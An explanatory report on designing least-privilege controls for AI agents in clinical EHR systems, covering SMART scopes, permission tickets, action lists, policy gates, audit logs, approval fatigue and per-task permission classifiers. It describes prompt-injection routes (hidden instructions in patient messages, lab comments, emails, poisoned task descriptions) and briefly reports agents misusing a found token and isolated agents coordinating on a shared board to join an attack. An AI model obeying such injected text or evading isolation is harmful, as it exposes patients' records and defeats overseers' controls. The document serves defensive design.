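Epic has supported the five-letter scopes since its August 2024 version. Hospitals on older versions have only `.read` and `.write`, so the closest scope for creating a draft prescription is `.write`, which would also allow changing and deleting prescriptions.

Epic also has its own list of permissions, which is more specific than the letters. Developers register their app for named interfaces, and the scopes it receives depend on both its request and its registration. Epic builds each name from a resource, an action, a subtype and a FHIR version, as in "Observation.Read (Vital Signs) (R4)". The refill agent's permissions correspond closely to three kinds of entry:

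| What the agent needs to do | Entries in Epic's list |
|---|---|
| View the medication list | MedicationRequest.Read and .Search (Signed Medication Order) |
| View laboratory results | Observation.Read and .Search (Labs) |
| Create a draft prescription | CDS Hooks MedicationRequest.Create (Unsigned Order) |

In Epic's public list, the only entries for creating medication orders are for unsigned ones, so apps that use these interfaces can only draft medication orders, even without a filter. The list also has an entry for creating vital signs but none for creating laboratory results, which solves much of the problem of letting an app record blood pressure without letting it create laboratory results. But the public list covers only part of what Epic offers, so other interfaces may allow more.

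CDS Hooks, which appears in the name of the draft entry, is a standard that lets an EHR call outside software at set points in a clinician's work, such as when the clinician opens a chart or selects an order. The software returns suggestions, which can include an unsigned order. This suits an agent that helps a clinician working in the chart. An agent that processes refill requests overnight probably could not use it, because no clinician would be there to trigger it.

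Epic also tells developers who use these ordering interfaces to give the hospital a list of the drugs their app can order. The hospital and the developer then match each drug to a code. If the EHR accepts only drugs with a code, this process would limit which drugs the agent can order, without experimental filters.

#### Oracle Health

According to Hong's *Support for new SMART App Launch v2.0.0 features* (2025), Oracle Health, another large EHR vendor, had added the five letters by January 2025. Apps that had already registered stayed on version 1, and their developers had to register again to use the new scopes. An older app may therefore still have broad write access even though its EHR supports narrower scopes.

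At that point, Oracle planned to introduce filters later in 2025, but only for apps that patients use and only for categories of Condition and Observation. A patient could then respond to a request for all diagnoses by sharing only health concerns. The filters would not help a clinic limit what its own refill agent can read.

### Permission Tickets

The Argonaut Project's draft *Permission Ticket Architecture* (August 2026) offers a possible way to limit a backend agent to one patient. It describes a signed file, called a ticket, that an app exchanges for an access token. The ticket specifies the patient, the limits on access (usually as a list of SMART scopes), an expiry time and, unless patients are requesting their own data, the person or organisation making the request.

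The organisation that issues the ticket first checks the facts behind it, such as the patient's identity and the requester's authority. The app then presents the ticket to the data holder, which is the organisation whose system has the records. The data holder verifies the app's identity and the issuer's signature, then looks for the patient. If it finds no match, or more than one, it must refuse. Otherwise, it issues a token for whatever access remains after combining five limits:

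E = *R* ∩ *T* ∩ *C* ∩ *K* ∩ *D*

Here *R* is what the app requests, *T* is what the ticket allows, *C* is what the data holder lets that app request, *K* is what the rules for that type of ticket allow, and *D* is what the data holder's own policy and software permit. If an agent requests prescriptions, laboratory results and clinical notes but its ticket lists only the first two, the token will not cover the notes. The draft's page on scopes, *Constraint*, suggests leaving a resource type out of the ticket when a person should review those records before release.

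If the data holder's software cannot enforce one of the ticket's access limits, it must reject the whole ticket. This rule prevents a server from dropping a limit and granting broader access, as could happen with the refill agent's `status=draft` filter.

A hospital could use the same idea for refill requests. When a patient's message arrived, the queue software would sign a ticket for that patient that listed the two reading scopes and expired after an hour. Even with no clinician present, the agent could exchange the ticket for a token that covered only that patient. Even if the message contained a malicious instruction, the agent could not add scopes to the ticket, because any change would invalidate the signature.

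How well this worked would depend on who could obtain tickets. If the agent could request a ticket from the queue for any patient, an attacker could get it to request 8,000 tickets. The draft does not define how apps request tickets from issuers, so the hospital would have to design that step. For example, it could issue a ticket only when the patient has a refill request waiting.

The draft also has limits. Its four ticket types cover patients who request their own records, people acting for patients, and two uses by insurers, so a hospital would have to define a new type for refills. The draft deals with releasing data, so creating the draft prescription would need another arrangement. A ticket can be tied to one app, but the access token it produces works for anyone who holds it unless the hospital adds further protection. An agent that found such a token in a stray file, as the PocketOS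 agent did, could use it until it expired.

Tickets could make an agent's actions easier to trace. They list the requester and the app separately, so a log could show that a particular agent read a result on behalf of a particular clinic. The Argonaut Project recommends that data holders record the requester for this purpose.

The draft does not distinguish between apps that people operate and apps that act autonomously. It lets the data holder, or the network of organisations the data holder belongs to, decide whether an AI agent may register and use tickets. An admitted agent goes through the same checks as any other app. A hospital that wanted stricter rules for agents, such as shorter expiry times or no access to notes, would have to know which of its registered apps are agents and set those rules itself.

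## Turning data permissions into a list of allowed clinical actions

An agent with the scope `patient/MedicationRequest.c` can create prescription records for one patient. It could renew a drug the patient already takes, start a new one or double a dose, because all three are the same operation in FHIR. A clinic that wants to allow only renewals has to write its own list of clinical actions and turn each one into limits that software can check.

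Tsipursky (2026), in *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents*, proposes that hospitals keep such a document for every agent. It would name the person responsible for the agent, list the systems and data the agent can access, and state which actions it may take alone and which someone must authorise first. Federal audit guidance calls for hospitals to classify access as read-only, modify or full. But Tsipursky points out that a hospital can know an agent has access to a chart without having decided whether it may move an appointment or message the patient. Many hospitals would be writing these documents late, since 28% of organisations in the Imprivata survey already had agents in production and another 44% were piloting them.

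### Building the list

The clinician who approves the list should be able to understand it without knowing FHIR. A clinic could build one for the refill agent in six steps:

1. Write down the agent's purpose. Here it is to prepare repeat prescriptions, at the current dose, for drugs the patient already takes. That wording already excludes new drugs and dose changes.
2. Trace the workflow with the staff who do the job now, including what they do when a test is out of date or a request makes no sense.
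3. Name each action as a clinician would. "Prepare a refill for signature" tells a doctor what will happen, while "create MedicationRequest" does not.
4. Separate reading, drafting, signing and sending. A draft has no effect until someone signs it, and the pharmacy starts work only when it receives the prescription. Some software may sign and send with one click, so the clinic has to check whether permission to do one includes the other.
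5. Set limits on each action's arguments, such as the patient, the drug and the number of calls.
6. Deny everything else.

The refill agent's three permissions all concern the patient's record. Tracing the workflow reveals a fourth action, returning the request to a nurse, which changes only the refill queue.

An action's name should also describe its effect, whichever tool produces it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes an agent that needs approval to email outsiders. The agent instead adds an outsider to a meeting, and the calendar sends that person the details. The approval rule applied to the email tool but not to the calendar, which had the same effect. Tallam recommends attaching the rule to the capability, in this case sending information outside, and applying it to every tool that needs that capability. Similarly,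 if a clinic's software texts patients whenever an appointment is cancelled, an agent that can cancel appointments can also trigger messages.

The finished list for the refill agent might look like this:

| Action | Patient | Limits on arguments | Call limit | Can staff undo it? | Approval required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the medication list | The one who made the request | Current prescriptions and those that ended in the past year | 3 per request | Nothing changes in the record, but nobody can take back leaked information | None |
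| Read relevant laboratory results | Same | Tests the clinic lists for that drug; latest two results of each | 3 per request | Same as above | None |
| Prepare a refill for signature | Same | An active, signed prescription for the requested drug; no controlled drugs | 1 draft per drug requested | Yes, a clinician can discard the draft | None to draft, but a clinician must sign before it goes to the pharmacy |
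| Return the request to a nurse | Same | A reason from a fixed list and a short note; refill queue only | 1 per request | Yes, the nurse can reassign it | None |
| Anything else, such as signing, sending or messaging | None | None | 0 | Does not apply | Software refuses, and staff do it themselves |

These limits are illustrative, and the clinic's prescribers and pharmacist would set the real ones. Allowing three reads lets the agent retry twice after a timeout. Limits per request don't restrict the number of requests, so the clinic would still need an hourly cap.

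The safest way to limit an argument is often to stop the agent from supplying it. To prepare a refill, the agent gives only the number of an existing prescription, and ordinary software copies the drug, dose and quantity from it. This keeps the agent from drafting 400 mg instead of 40 mg, an error that SMART scopes cannot prevent.

### Sorting actions by whether staff can undo them

The column on undoing an action helps decide how closely to check it. In *Healthcare AI Governance*, Chase Hughes (2026) proposes asking whether an action is reversible, whether it touches a live system of record, and how far its effects spread before a person notices. Hughes argues that hospitals have spent decades controlling who may see what, which is the wrong question for agents. On this view, an agent that can only read the live record is less dangerous than one that can write to it.

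That ranking works for damage to records but understates the harm from disclosure, because a hospital can restore an overwritten medication list but cannot undo the disclosure of a patient's HIV result to an outsider.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September survey of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) suggest three tiers. Low-risk reads proceed with a narrow credential and a log entry, medium-risk operations need a check by the server, and a person approves high-consequence actions such as external messages, payments and deletions. For clinical work it helps to split the middle tier, because a draft that nobody acts on is much safer than a change that takes effect at once:

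| Tier | Clinical examples | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Medication list, laboratory results | Automatic, with a log entry |
| Drafts that wait for a person | Unsigned prescription, unsigned note | Automatic check of every argument |
| Changes staff can reverse | Booking an appointment, editing a medication list | Automatic check, a cap on volume, and review of a sample |
| Changes nobody can fully reverse | Sending a prescription, messaging a patient, releasing records | A named person approves each one |

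An action can move down this table as time passes. Staff can easily correct an edited medication list until another clinician prescribes from it. A pharmacy can cancel a prescription before the patient collects it but not after the patient has taken the tablets. The clinic should therefore choose each action's tier based on both how long an error is likely to go unnoticed and whether the software has an undo button.

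### Five levels at which software can apply a limit

Surapani and colleagues describe five levels for enforcing least privilege, and the refill agent's list uses all of them.

The tool inventory determines which tools are visible to the model. The refill agent's inventory contains four tools. Agents tend to call tools they don't need when those tools are related to their task, so leaving out the other clinical tools should also reduce unnecessary calls.

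At the invocation level, software checks whether the agent may use a listed tool at the current step. For example, it could block the agent from preparing a refill until both reads have succeeded, and again after the agent has returned the request to a nurse.

Argument limits restrict the contents of each call. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email tool that distinguishes drafts from sent messages and internal recipients from external ones. For the refill agent, the gate checks that the prescription is active and belongs to the right patient.

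Limits on data apply to what a tool returns. The laboratory tool could return the test's name, value, unit and date, and leave out the free-text comment, which might mention an unrelated condition or contain a hidden instruction. But the comment might also explain that the sample was damaged and the potassium value is unreliable, so a pharmacist or doctor should help decide which fields to remove.

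Delegation limits matter when one agent gives part of its work to another, called a sub-agent. Let *K₁* to *Kₙ* be the sets of permissions granted at each step, from the clinic's original grant to the last sub-agent. In Tallam's model, the last sub-agent's effective permissions are:

K* = *K₁* ∩ *K₂* ∩ … ∩ *Kₙ*

If the refill agent asks a sub-agent to interpret kidney results and passes on only permission to read them, the sub-agent cannot draft a prescription, even if it can do so for other tasks.

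Such limits may not contain a group of agents that find another way to cooperate. Tsipursky cites OpenAI cybersecurity tests in which about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The five levels also don't limit what an agent can infer by combining facts it is allowed to read. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the literature that limits such inferences relative to the agent's task.

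They still see a use for job roles, as an outer boundary within which finer checks such as the action list operate.

### Why the check belongs outside the model

A gate built from fixed rules gives the same answer each time it receives the same facts. If a clinic instead puts the whole list in the agent's instructions, the model will follow it only with some probability, nobody can prove that it will do so for every possible input, and there will be no record of a policy decision for an auditor to examine. Surapani and colleagues accept that training and instructions do make unauthorised calls less frequent.

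The gate also has to get those facts from a source other than the model. If it relies on the agent to identify the patient for the request, the model is still in control. For the refill agent, the queue software records the patient and the drug before the agent starts, and the gate compares each call with that record.

The gate's location determines what it can check. A gate close to the model can take account of the task and what the agent has read, but the agent can bypass it by finding another route to the EHR. The EHR's access control is much harder to bypass, but it couldn't check whether the patient asked for lisinopril or a sleeping pill. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places. The refill agent could have a gate that enforces the action list and a credential whose scopes limit the damage if something gets past the gate. The tools should hold that credential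 so that the agent never has a token it could use directly.

### A narrow tool or a general one

A developer can build the drafting action in two ways. The first is a narrow tool that accepts a prescription number and can only create an unsigned copy. The second is a general tool that accepts any type of record and any content, with a policy check that blocks calls that aren't allowed. Progent, a research system covered in the survey, takes the second approach and checks each call against rules about tool names and arguments.

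The general tool can serve many agents, the clinic can change its rules without new code, and all the decisions go into one log. But for prescriptions, its policy has to cover every field that could cause harm. A 40 mg dose limit does little good if the agent can write "take ten tablets" in the instructions. The policy must also handle units, repeat counts, start dates and any field the vendor adds later.

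With the narrow tool, the agent cannot fill in those fields. This leaves less to check, and a clinician can understand the tool from its name and its single argument. However, someone has to write and test a new tool for each new action. A narrow tool can also be misleading. Surapani and colleagues warn of tools whose behaviour no longer matches their description, as when a software update makes "prepare a refill" send routine prescriptions automatically.

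For actions that write to the record, a narrow tool is usually better, with a policy check behind it to catch mistakes in the tool. A general tool is easier to justify for reading, where requests vary more and a mistake does not alter the record. If the EHR's interface offers only a general write function, the developer can build the narrow tool on top of it and block the agent from calling the general function directly.

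### One allowed call and one refused call

Suppose a patient selects lisinopril on the clinic's refill form and adds a message: "Could you do my husband's too? The number on his bottle is 88213." The queue software opens request 118 and records the patient and the drug. The agent then reads her medication list and her latest potassium and kidney results, which are recent and normal.

For each call, the gate needs the action *a*, its arguments *x*, and the patient *p* recorded for the request. It allows the call only if all five conditions hold:

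- *a* is on the agent's list.
- The record that *x* refers to belongs to *p*.
- *x* is within the limits for *a*.
- The agent has not reached the call limit for *a*.
- Any earlier steps that *a* requires are complete.

The agent first calls "prepare a refill for signature" with the patient's own prescription number, 70551. The gate looks up the prescription and finds that it is active and signed, is for lisinopril, and belongs to the patient. The agent has completed both reads and has not yet made a draft. The gate allows the call, and the tool copies the prescription into an unsigned draft.

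Next, the agent tries to help the husband by calling the same tool for prescription 88213. The gate blocks the call because this prescription belongs to someone else. It returns only a message that the request does not cover this prescription, because a fuller explanation could reveal the husband's drug. The agent then returns the request to a nurse, who can ask the husband to submit his own request.

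Nobody in this example is attacking the clinic, and the gate does not need to detect whether the message is suspicious. Surapani and colleagues make the same point with a calendar assistant that reads an invitation containing a request for salary data. Their gate blocks the resulting calls because they fall outside the task, without classifying the text as malicious.

The log should cover both calls in enough detail for someone to reconstruct them:

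| Log field | Allowed call | Refused call |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Refill request 118, lisinopril | Refill request 118, lisinopril |
| Agent and owner | Refill agent; lead refill nurse | Refill agent; lead refill nurse |
| Action | Prepare a refill for signature | Prepare a refill for signature |
| Argument | Prescription 70551 | Prescription 88213 |
| Source of the argument | Medication list | Patient's message |
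| Decision and rule | Allowed; all conditions met | Refused; wrong patient |
| List version | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Result | Unsigned draft created | Nothing written |

The source of the argument is the hardest of these to record, because the software has to track where each piece of text came from. Recording the source is also very useful to an investigator, because it shows that the number came from a patient's message. Most organisations are far from keeping this kind of record. Surapani and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

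The clinic should also limit who can read the log, because it contains health information. The agent should have no permission to change the log.

### Two published designs

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe a more elaborate gate for clinical coordination, such as arranging a patient's move from hospital to a nursing facility. Their agent can only propose actions. A separate layer checks each proposal in a fixed order and stops at the first failure:

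1. Is the action within the agent's scope, privacy limits and inherited permissions?
2. Does every claim point to a source in the record?
3. Do the hospital's policies allow this step now?
4. Is the proposal complete and consistent?
5. What is the risk, who is responsible, and who must sign?

The layer then approves the proposal, returns it for revision, blocks it or passes it to a person. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them. Each type of task starts in shadow mode, in which the system drafts actions but does not carry them out. The system can later carry out those tasks with human approval, and eventually some low-risk administrative tasks without it. If near misses or delays increase, the software automatically reduces the agent's autonomy.

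Wu and colleagues tested the checks by inserting faults, such as an invented policy number or out-of-date patient data, into proposals. The checks caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in proposals for synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 in proposals based on real hospital records. They added about a tenth of a second to transactions that typically took around 25 seconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

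The test provides much less evidence about whether the system would be useful. No transaction reached approval, partly because the test records lacked required documents, so the results show that the layer can stop faulty proposals but not that it lets good ones through. Wu and colleagues also derived the faults from the layer's own rules, so a different set of errors might be harder to catch. They have not built the medication refill workflow or the connection that would write to a commercial EHR. They make no claim of clinical benefit and plan a trial at Duke Health. Three of the five authors are inventors on a related patent application.

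Tallam's five-plane architecture covers business agents in general, with a clinical documentation agent as one example. A reasoning plane makes each decision, and four others carry it out through the organisation's existing controls on networks, identities, devices and data. Besides allowing or denying a call, the architecture can, for example, rewrite the call's arguments, remove a permission for the rest of the session or ask a person.

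The documentation agent summarises records, retrieves earlier results and drafts notes and referral letters. If a clinician asks for a summary of a patient's cardiology history, the data plane narrows the search to relevant records before the agent reads anything. Tallam argues that filtering the answer afterwards is too late, because by then the agent has seen more than it needed. But someone must first decide which records are relevant. Some psychiatric drugs affect heart rhythm, so a filter that returned only cardiology notes could leave out something the cardiologist needs.

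There is even less evidence for this design. Tallam built and tested the decision-making core, which took microseconds per decision, but did not evaluate the full system with a live agent. The clinical example describes how the design would work and involved no patients, clinicians or EHR. Both designs are useful as detailed proposals, but a hospital that adopted either would be among the first to learn how it performs in practice.

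### What human approval can add

Human approval suits actions that are rare, consequential and hard to reverse, provided the person approving has the knowledge and time to judge them. A clinician's sign-off on a refill fits this description fairly well, although refills are common. If clinicians had to approve every step, including each read of a medication list, they would soon stop paying attention and might approve the final prescription without checking it.

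To support this concern, Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By default, Claude Code asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the approval rate at 97%.

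Neither rate alone shows that people were careless. If 2% of prompts were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 98%. To measure attention, someone has to include requests known to be dangerous and count how many of them people reject.

In a test of this kind by Anthropic, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the software site Hyrax. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall over time. These results are much stronger evidence of fatigue than the 93% figure, although Anthropic used them to justify a change to its own product. The classifier also let 116 dangerous commands through, so it would not be a safe replacement for a signature on a prescription.

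Hyrax also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before it started work. People may look more carefully at a few substantial decisions than at a stream of small ones. They may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure does not measure how many dangerous plans they would catch.

Prescribers differ from software testers in training and legal responsibility, and would probably catch more errors, but a clinic handles so many requests that some would still get through. Suppose a clinic handles 50,000 refill requests a year and one in 200 of the agent's drafts is wrong, for a total of 250. Clinicians would sign 25 of those if they caught 90%, and 216 if they did no better than Anthropic's testers. Requiring a clinician's signature is therefore no reason to loosen the argument limits, which prevent some errors before anyone has to notice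 them.

Surapani and colleagues recommend that the approval screen show the operation, its arguments and the sources that influenced it, with options to edit or narrow the request as well as approve or refuse it. For a refill, the screen could show the old and new prescriptions side by side, the dates of the test results, and any calls the gate refused. Parkinson and colleagues say ordinary software should assemble these facts, because a hidden instruction could shape an explanation written by the agent. They also suggest grouping related requests. In their worked example, the owner sees one unusual request for access to 22 private code repositories instead of 22 separate prompts. Nobody has yet tested whether these designs help owners make better decisions.

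A clinic can also monitor its approvers. ClinGuard compares its own approval rate with a baseline for each unit and raises an alarm if rejections disappear. A clinic could monitor signature rates the same way, or occasionally insert a draft with a known error, as long as the software stops that draft from reaching the pharmacy if someone signs it.

### Keeping the list current

Clinical work changes constantly, and each change can make the list wrong. If the laboratory gives its potassium test a new code, the refill agent will find no recent result and send every lisinopril request to a nurse. This is safe but creates extra work for nurses. Changes that let the agent do more are harder to notice. If a vendor adds a "send now" option to the drafting function, the agent may become able to send its drafts without anyone at the clinic changing its permissions. Surapani and colleagues recommend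 new approval whenever an agent gains a tool, a tool's definition changes, or the agent starts to delegate work.

Reviewing the lists takes time. A hospital with 30 agents, each with five actions and four limits per action, would have 600 limits to maintain. Reviewing each limit twice a year, at ten minutes per review, would take 200 hours a year, not including fixes and testing. Sharing some definitions between agents, such as "read relevant laboratory results", would reduce the work, but a mistake in a shared definition would affect every agent that used it.

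Wu and colleagues treat this maintenance as a continuing operating cost. Every rule and threshold in ClinGuard needs an owner, a review cycle and a decision about when to retire it. They note that the software can record this process, but people have to carry it out. Before a changed rule takes effect, they replay stored transactions to see which ones it would newly allow or block. A clinic could do this with its refill log. If a proposed limit would have blocked 300 refills that clinicians signed last month, staff could find out why before the limit affects patients.

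The log can also show when the list no longer fits the work. If the gate keeps refusing the same kind of call for legitimate requests, the list may be missing an action. If the agent has not used an action for six months, the owner can consider removing it. Removals are easy to neglect because nobody complains about a permission that is too broad. Parkinson and colleagues warn that additions that are each reasonable can gradually give an agent far more access than it needs. An expiry date on each addition would require someone to justify keeping it.

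If approval takes too long, staff may avoid the process. Surapani and colleagues observe that developers work around controls when the approved route is harder than the unapproved one, and hospitals already have many AI tools that their IT departments never approved. If a clinic takes two months to add one laboratory test to the refill agent's list, someone may connect a different agent through a doctor's login.

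## Working out the permissions for each task, and the cost of granting too little

A fixed list of permissions suits the refill agent because nearly every request needs the same four actions. If the clinic extended the agent to everything patients send through its portal, one message might ask for a refill, the next might ask to move an appointment, and another might ask what a test result means. A single list would have to cover all of these, so the agent could cancel appointments while renewing lisinopril, and it would regain many of the unneeded permissions that came with the job role. The clinic could instead have software work out a new list for each message and withdraw those permissions when the agent finishes.

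That software has to predict which permissions each task needs. An over-grant gives a task a permission it does not need, which an attacker or an agent that makes a mistake might then use. An under-grant withholds a permission the task needs, so the agent fails or a person has to step in. Staff can correct a fixed list once, but software that writes a new list for every message can make a new mistake each time.

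### Noyan's test on office tasks

In September 2026, Noyan measured both errors on 600 requests to AI agents at a fictional company with six departments. A language model generated the requests and labelled each with the fewest permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. An independent expert's labels agreed almost perfectly with the model's. Noyan used 500 requests for training and the other 100 for testing.

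An agent receives a permission only if it passes three checks:

1. The role ceiling allows the agent's department to hold it.
2. A task classifier predicts that the request needs it. The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a small language model that reads the request and gives each permission a confidence score. A high-risk permission needs a score of 0.8, a medium-risk one 0.6 and a low-risk one 0.4.
3. No policy prohibition removes it. Each prohibition breaks up a dangerous pair, for example by taking away web requests from an agent that can also read the company database.

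Four of the 15 permissions are high-risk and weigh 3 units each, eight are medium-risk and weigh 2, and three are low-risk and weigh 1. An agent with all of them holds (4 × 3) + (8 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 31 units. The table shows how much of this total each method removed, on average, across the 100 test tasks.

| Method | Units removed | Units left | Share removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
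|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant everything | 0 | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling | 8.65 | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier | 26.11 | 4.89 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 26.15 | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

In a company that already limits its agents by role, adding the classifier removed 17.5 of the remaining 22.35 units, or 78%.

The 84.4% score overstates how well the method works because it counts every permission removed, including those the task needed. If the classifier wrongly withholds database access, the score rises by 3 units. An agent with no permissions would score 100% but could do nothing. Adding the role ceiling raised the score from 84.2% to 84.4%, and that increase came entirely from two tasks that lost a permission they needed.

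Noyan's separate figure for over-grants is more informative. Of the 4.85 units left to the average task, only about 0.53 were unnecessary, but the method granted too little to 23 tasks in 100. With so few test tasks, the true rate of under-granting could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 32%.

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real deployment. The under-grant rate, which is the share of tasks denied a permission they needed, had to be below 10%. Precision, which is the share of grants that tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions, had to reach 0.90. No configuration met both conditions. RoBERTa-large's lowest under-grant rate was 16%, with a precision of 0.83. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six worked examples, reached 10%, but its precision fell to 0.70.

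The balance between the two errors depended on the model. With the same, slightly looser thresholds, RoBERTa-large granted too much on 23% of tasks and too little on 21%, while Haiku 4.5 granted too much on 42% and too little on 11%. Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025, so a current model might make considerably fewer errors of both kinds.

#### Coarse permissions and blunt prohibitions

Much of the remaining over-granting came from permissions that were too broad. "Read the database" covered both harmless and sensitive tables, and alone accounted for 34% of the weighted excess. When Noyan tried using a fixed list of approved cases to decide about external email, precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940 and the classifier's under-grants fell from 21% to 18%. Noyan concludes that finer permissions would now help more than a better classifier.

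That conclusion fits the over-grants better than the under-grants, which were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions. Haiku's lower under-grant rate also suggests that the choice of model still matters. A clinic would face both over-grants and under-grants. Permission to read all of a patient's observations is as coarse as Noyan's database permission. Limiting it to laboratory results would reduce over-granting, but the classifier could still fail to predict that a refill needs those results.

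The policy prohibitions removed nothing in the main test because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. To test them as a backstop, Noyan removed the classifier and applied them to the role ceilings. The prohibitions cut the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 57 legitimate tasks, including 31% of those in the data department. All but one of the 57 needed only one permission from the forbidden pair. In a clinic, a rule that withdrew messaging from any agent able to read notes would similarly block appointment reminders that don't involve notes. Noyan therefore recommends enforcing such rules during the task, when an agent that has used one permission tries to use the other, though nobody has tested this approach.

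#### What the test leaves out

The requests were synthetic and all legitimate, and they covered office work with no patients or clinical staff. The same six departments appeared in training and testing, so the classifier may have partly learned their habits and might do worse at a new organisation.

Noyan treats the classifier as trustworthy but accepts that it will grant too many permissions if someone poisons the task description. This is a serious weakness for a portal agent, because the task description is whatever the sender types. A message that asks for a refill and adds "please send my full record to my new doctor" could lead the classifier to grant permission to send records. The clinic could reduce the risk by having patients choose a request type from a menu and giving the classifier only that choice. If the menu is short, though, the clinic might as well write a fixed list of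 permissions for each item and drop the classifier.

A clinic could first test a classifier in what Noyan calls observe-only mode, where it logs its decisions without blocking anything. Staff could then count how often it would have granted too few permissions on real requests, before any such error delayed a patient.

### Other ways to set permissions for a task

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system that works out the exact calls a task implies, including their arguments. The user signs the text of the task so that the agent cannot alter it. When the task begins, each server with relevant tools uses a language model to translate the text into a short program, and ordinary code then uses the program to derive the calls the server should expect. If the task is to pay a quarter of a credit-card balance and the card company reports $1,200, the bank accepts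 a payment of $300 but queries one of $301. The card company signs the balance, so the agent cannot substitute another figure. PAuth stopped all 634 test calls that departed from the task. It accepted 71 of 100 legitimate tasks as first worded, and all 100 after the researchers rewrote the vague ones. When PAuth stops a call, it sends the user a specific question. "Renew lisinopril if recent tests are normal" would raise such questions unless the clinic first defined "recent" and "normal" numerically.

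*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes software that decides at every step which tool calls to allow. It first lists the agent's tools and labels each one low-risk or high-risk. During the task, it reviews the calls the agent proposes and a running summary of progress. Low-risk tools stay available for low-risk steps, while a high-risk call needs approval from a language model that sees only the summary. The researchers evaluated it on AgentDojo, a common test in which agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks while some of the data contains hidden instructions. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the attack success rate fell from 24.3% to 2.3%, and the share of attack-free tasks completed rose from 71.1% to 77.1%. Tasks took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much. By default, AgenTRIM labels reading as low-risk, so it would do little to stop a portal agent from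 opening unnecessary notes. Betser and colleagues acknowledge that reading medical records can itself be high-risk and suggest relabelling such tools, but completion dropped substantially when they labelled every tool high-risk.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a policy for each request before the agent starts. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and context the developer trusts, such as file names and email addresses. It does not receive the contents of emails, so instructions hidden there cannot change the policy. Ordinary code then checks each call against the policy. In a small test, an agent completed an average of 12.0 of 20 computing tasks under Conseca, compared with 14.0 with no policy and none under a fixed policy that banned all changes. The test also included a planted email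 that told the agent to forward security reports. Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Conseca, can make a permission depend on what the agent has already done and read. For example, it can allow a refund only to a sender who appears in the account's recent transactions. With four recent models, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than unrestricted agents. The researchers then assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy left any route to the attacker's goal. Sapien closed off 93% to 95% of attacks, while a list of allowed tools written for each task closed off 83% to 87%. On a set of longer tasks, where the attacks misused tools the task needed, Sapien closed off 65% and the tool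 list 32% for one model. Even a tool list tailored to the task therefore leaves many attacks possible unless it also limits the arguments passed to each tool.

Sapien took 43 to 100 seconds to write a policy for a short task, depending on the model. That delay should matter little when an agent works through refills overnight, but a clinician waiting at a patient's chart might not tolerate it.

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which lets permissions expand and contract during a task. The owner sets a small baseline and an outer limit, and the organisation's security staff list combinations that no agent may ever hold. Within those bounds, the agent can request a temporary permission, which it pays for by the minute from a limited budget. The cost per minute is:

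ρ = *s* × Σ *h* · *w*

Here *w* is the permission's weight, and *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier *s* is 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination already present in the session. For the lethal trifecta, *s* is 1.5 when one of the three elements is present and 3 when two are, and the software blocks the third no matter how much budget remains. If the portal agent has read an untrusted message and opened a private chart, a further read with a weight of 1 uses 3 units of the budget per minute, or 30 units over ten minutes. When the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline.

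Applied literally, these rules could stop the refill agent from working. The agent reads private data, may read a patient's message, and creates a draft, which counts as the third element of the trifecta because the proposal includes any channel that changes data. The clinic would have to exempt unsigned drafts or keep patients' free text away from the agent. Parkinson and colleagues offer only an illustrative simulation, so nobody yet knows how often such a system would interrupt ordinary work.

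### What refusals cost in a hospital

Noyan prefers a classifier that errs towards refusal, because granting too few permissions gives an attacker nothing to use. That is reasonable for office work, but in a hospital, missing permissions can hurt the patient. An agent that cannot see an allergy may draft a prescription for the wrong drug, and one that cannot finish a refill may leave someone without tablets over a weekend. A day's delay is harmless for most refills but could be dangerous for a patient who has just run out of an anti-seizure drug.

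Hospital staff already deal with access rules that don't fit their work, and "break the glass" overrides give some idea of how often. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a review of methods for detecting unusual staff behaviour, cites a Norwegian study of self-authorisation, in which staff grant themselves access to a record. Staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way, and roughly 45% of users had done so. Rostad and Edsberg likewise found that such access was too common at one hospital to count as exceptional.

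These figures show that a low rate of misfit can affect a large share of patients. Staff open a patient's record many times, and one override is enough to put it in the count. If they opened each record 50 times and needed an override on a random 1.4% of those occasions, about half of the records would have at least one. The figures therefore do not mean that the software refused half of all attempts to open a record. They also do not show how many overrides were urgent, since people sometimes use an override because it is the quickest way to do routine work.

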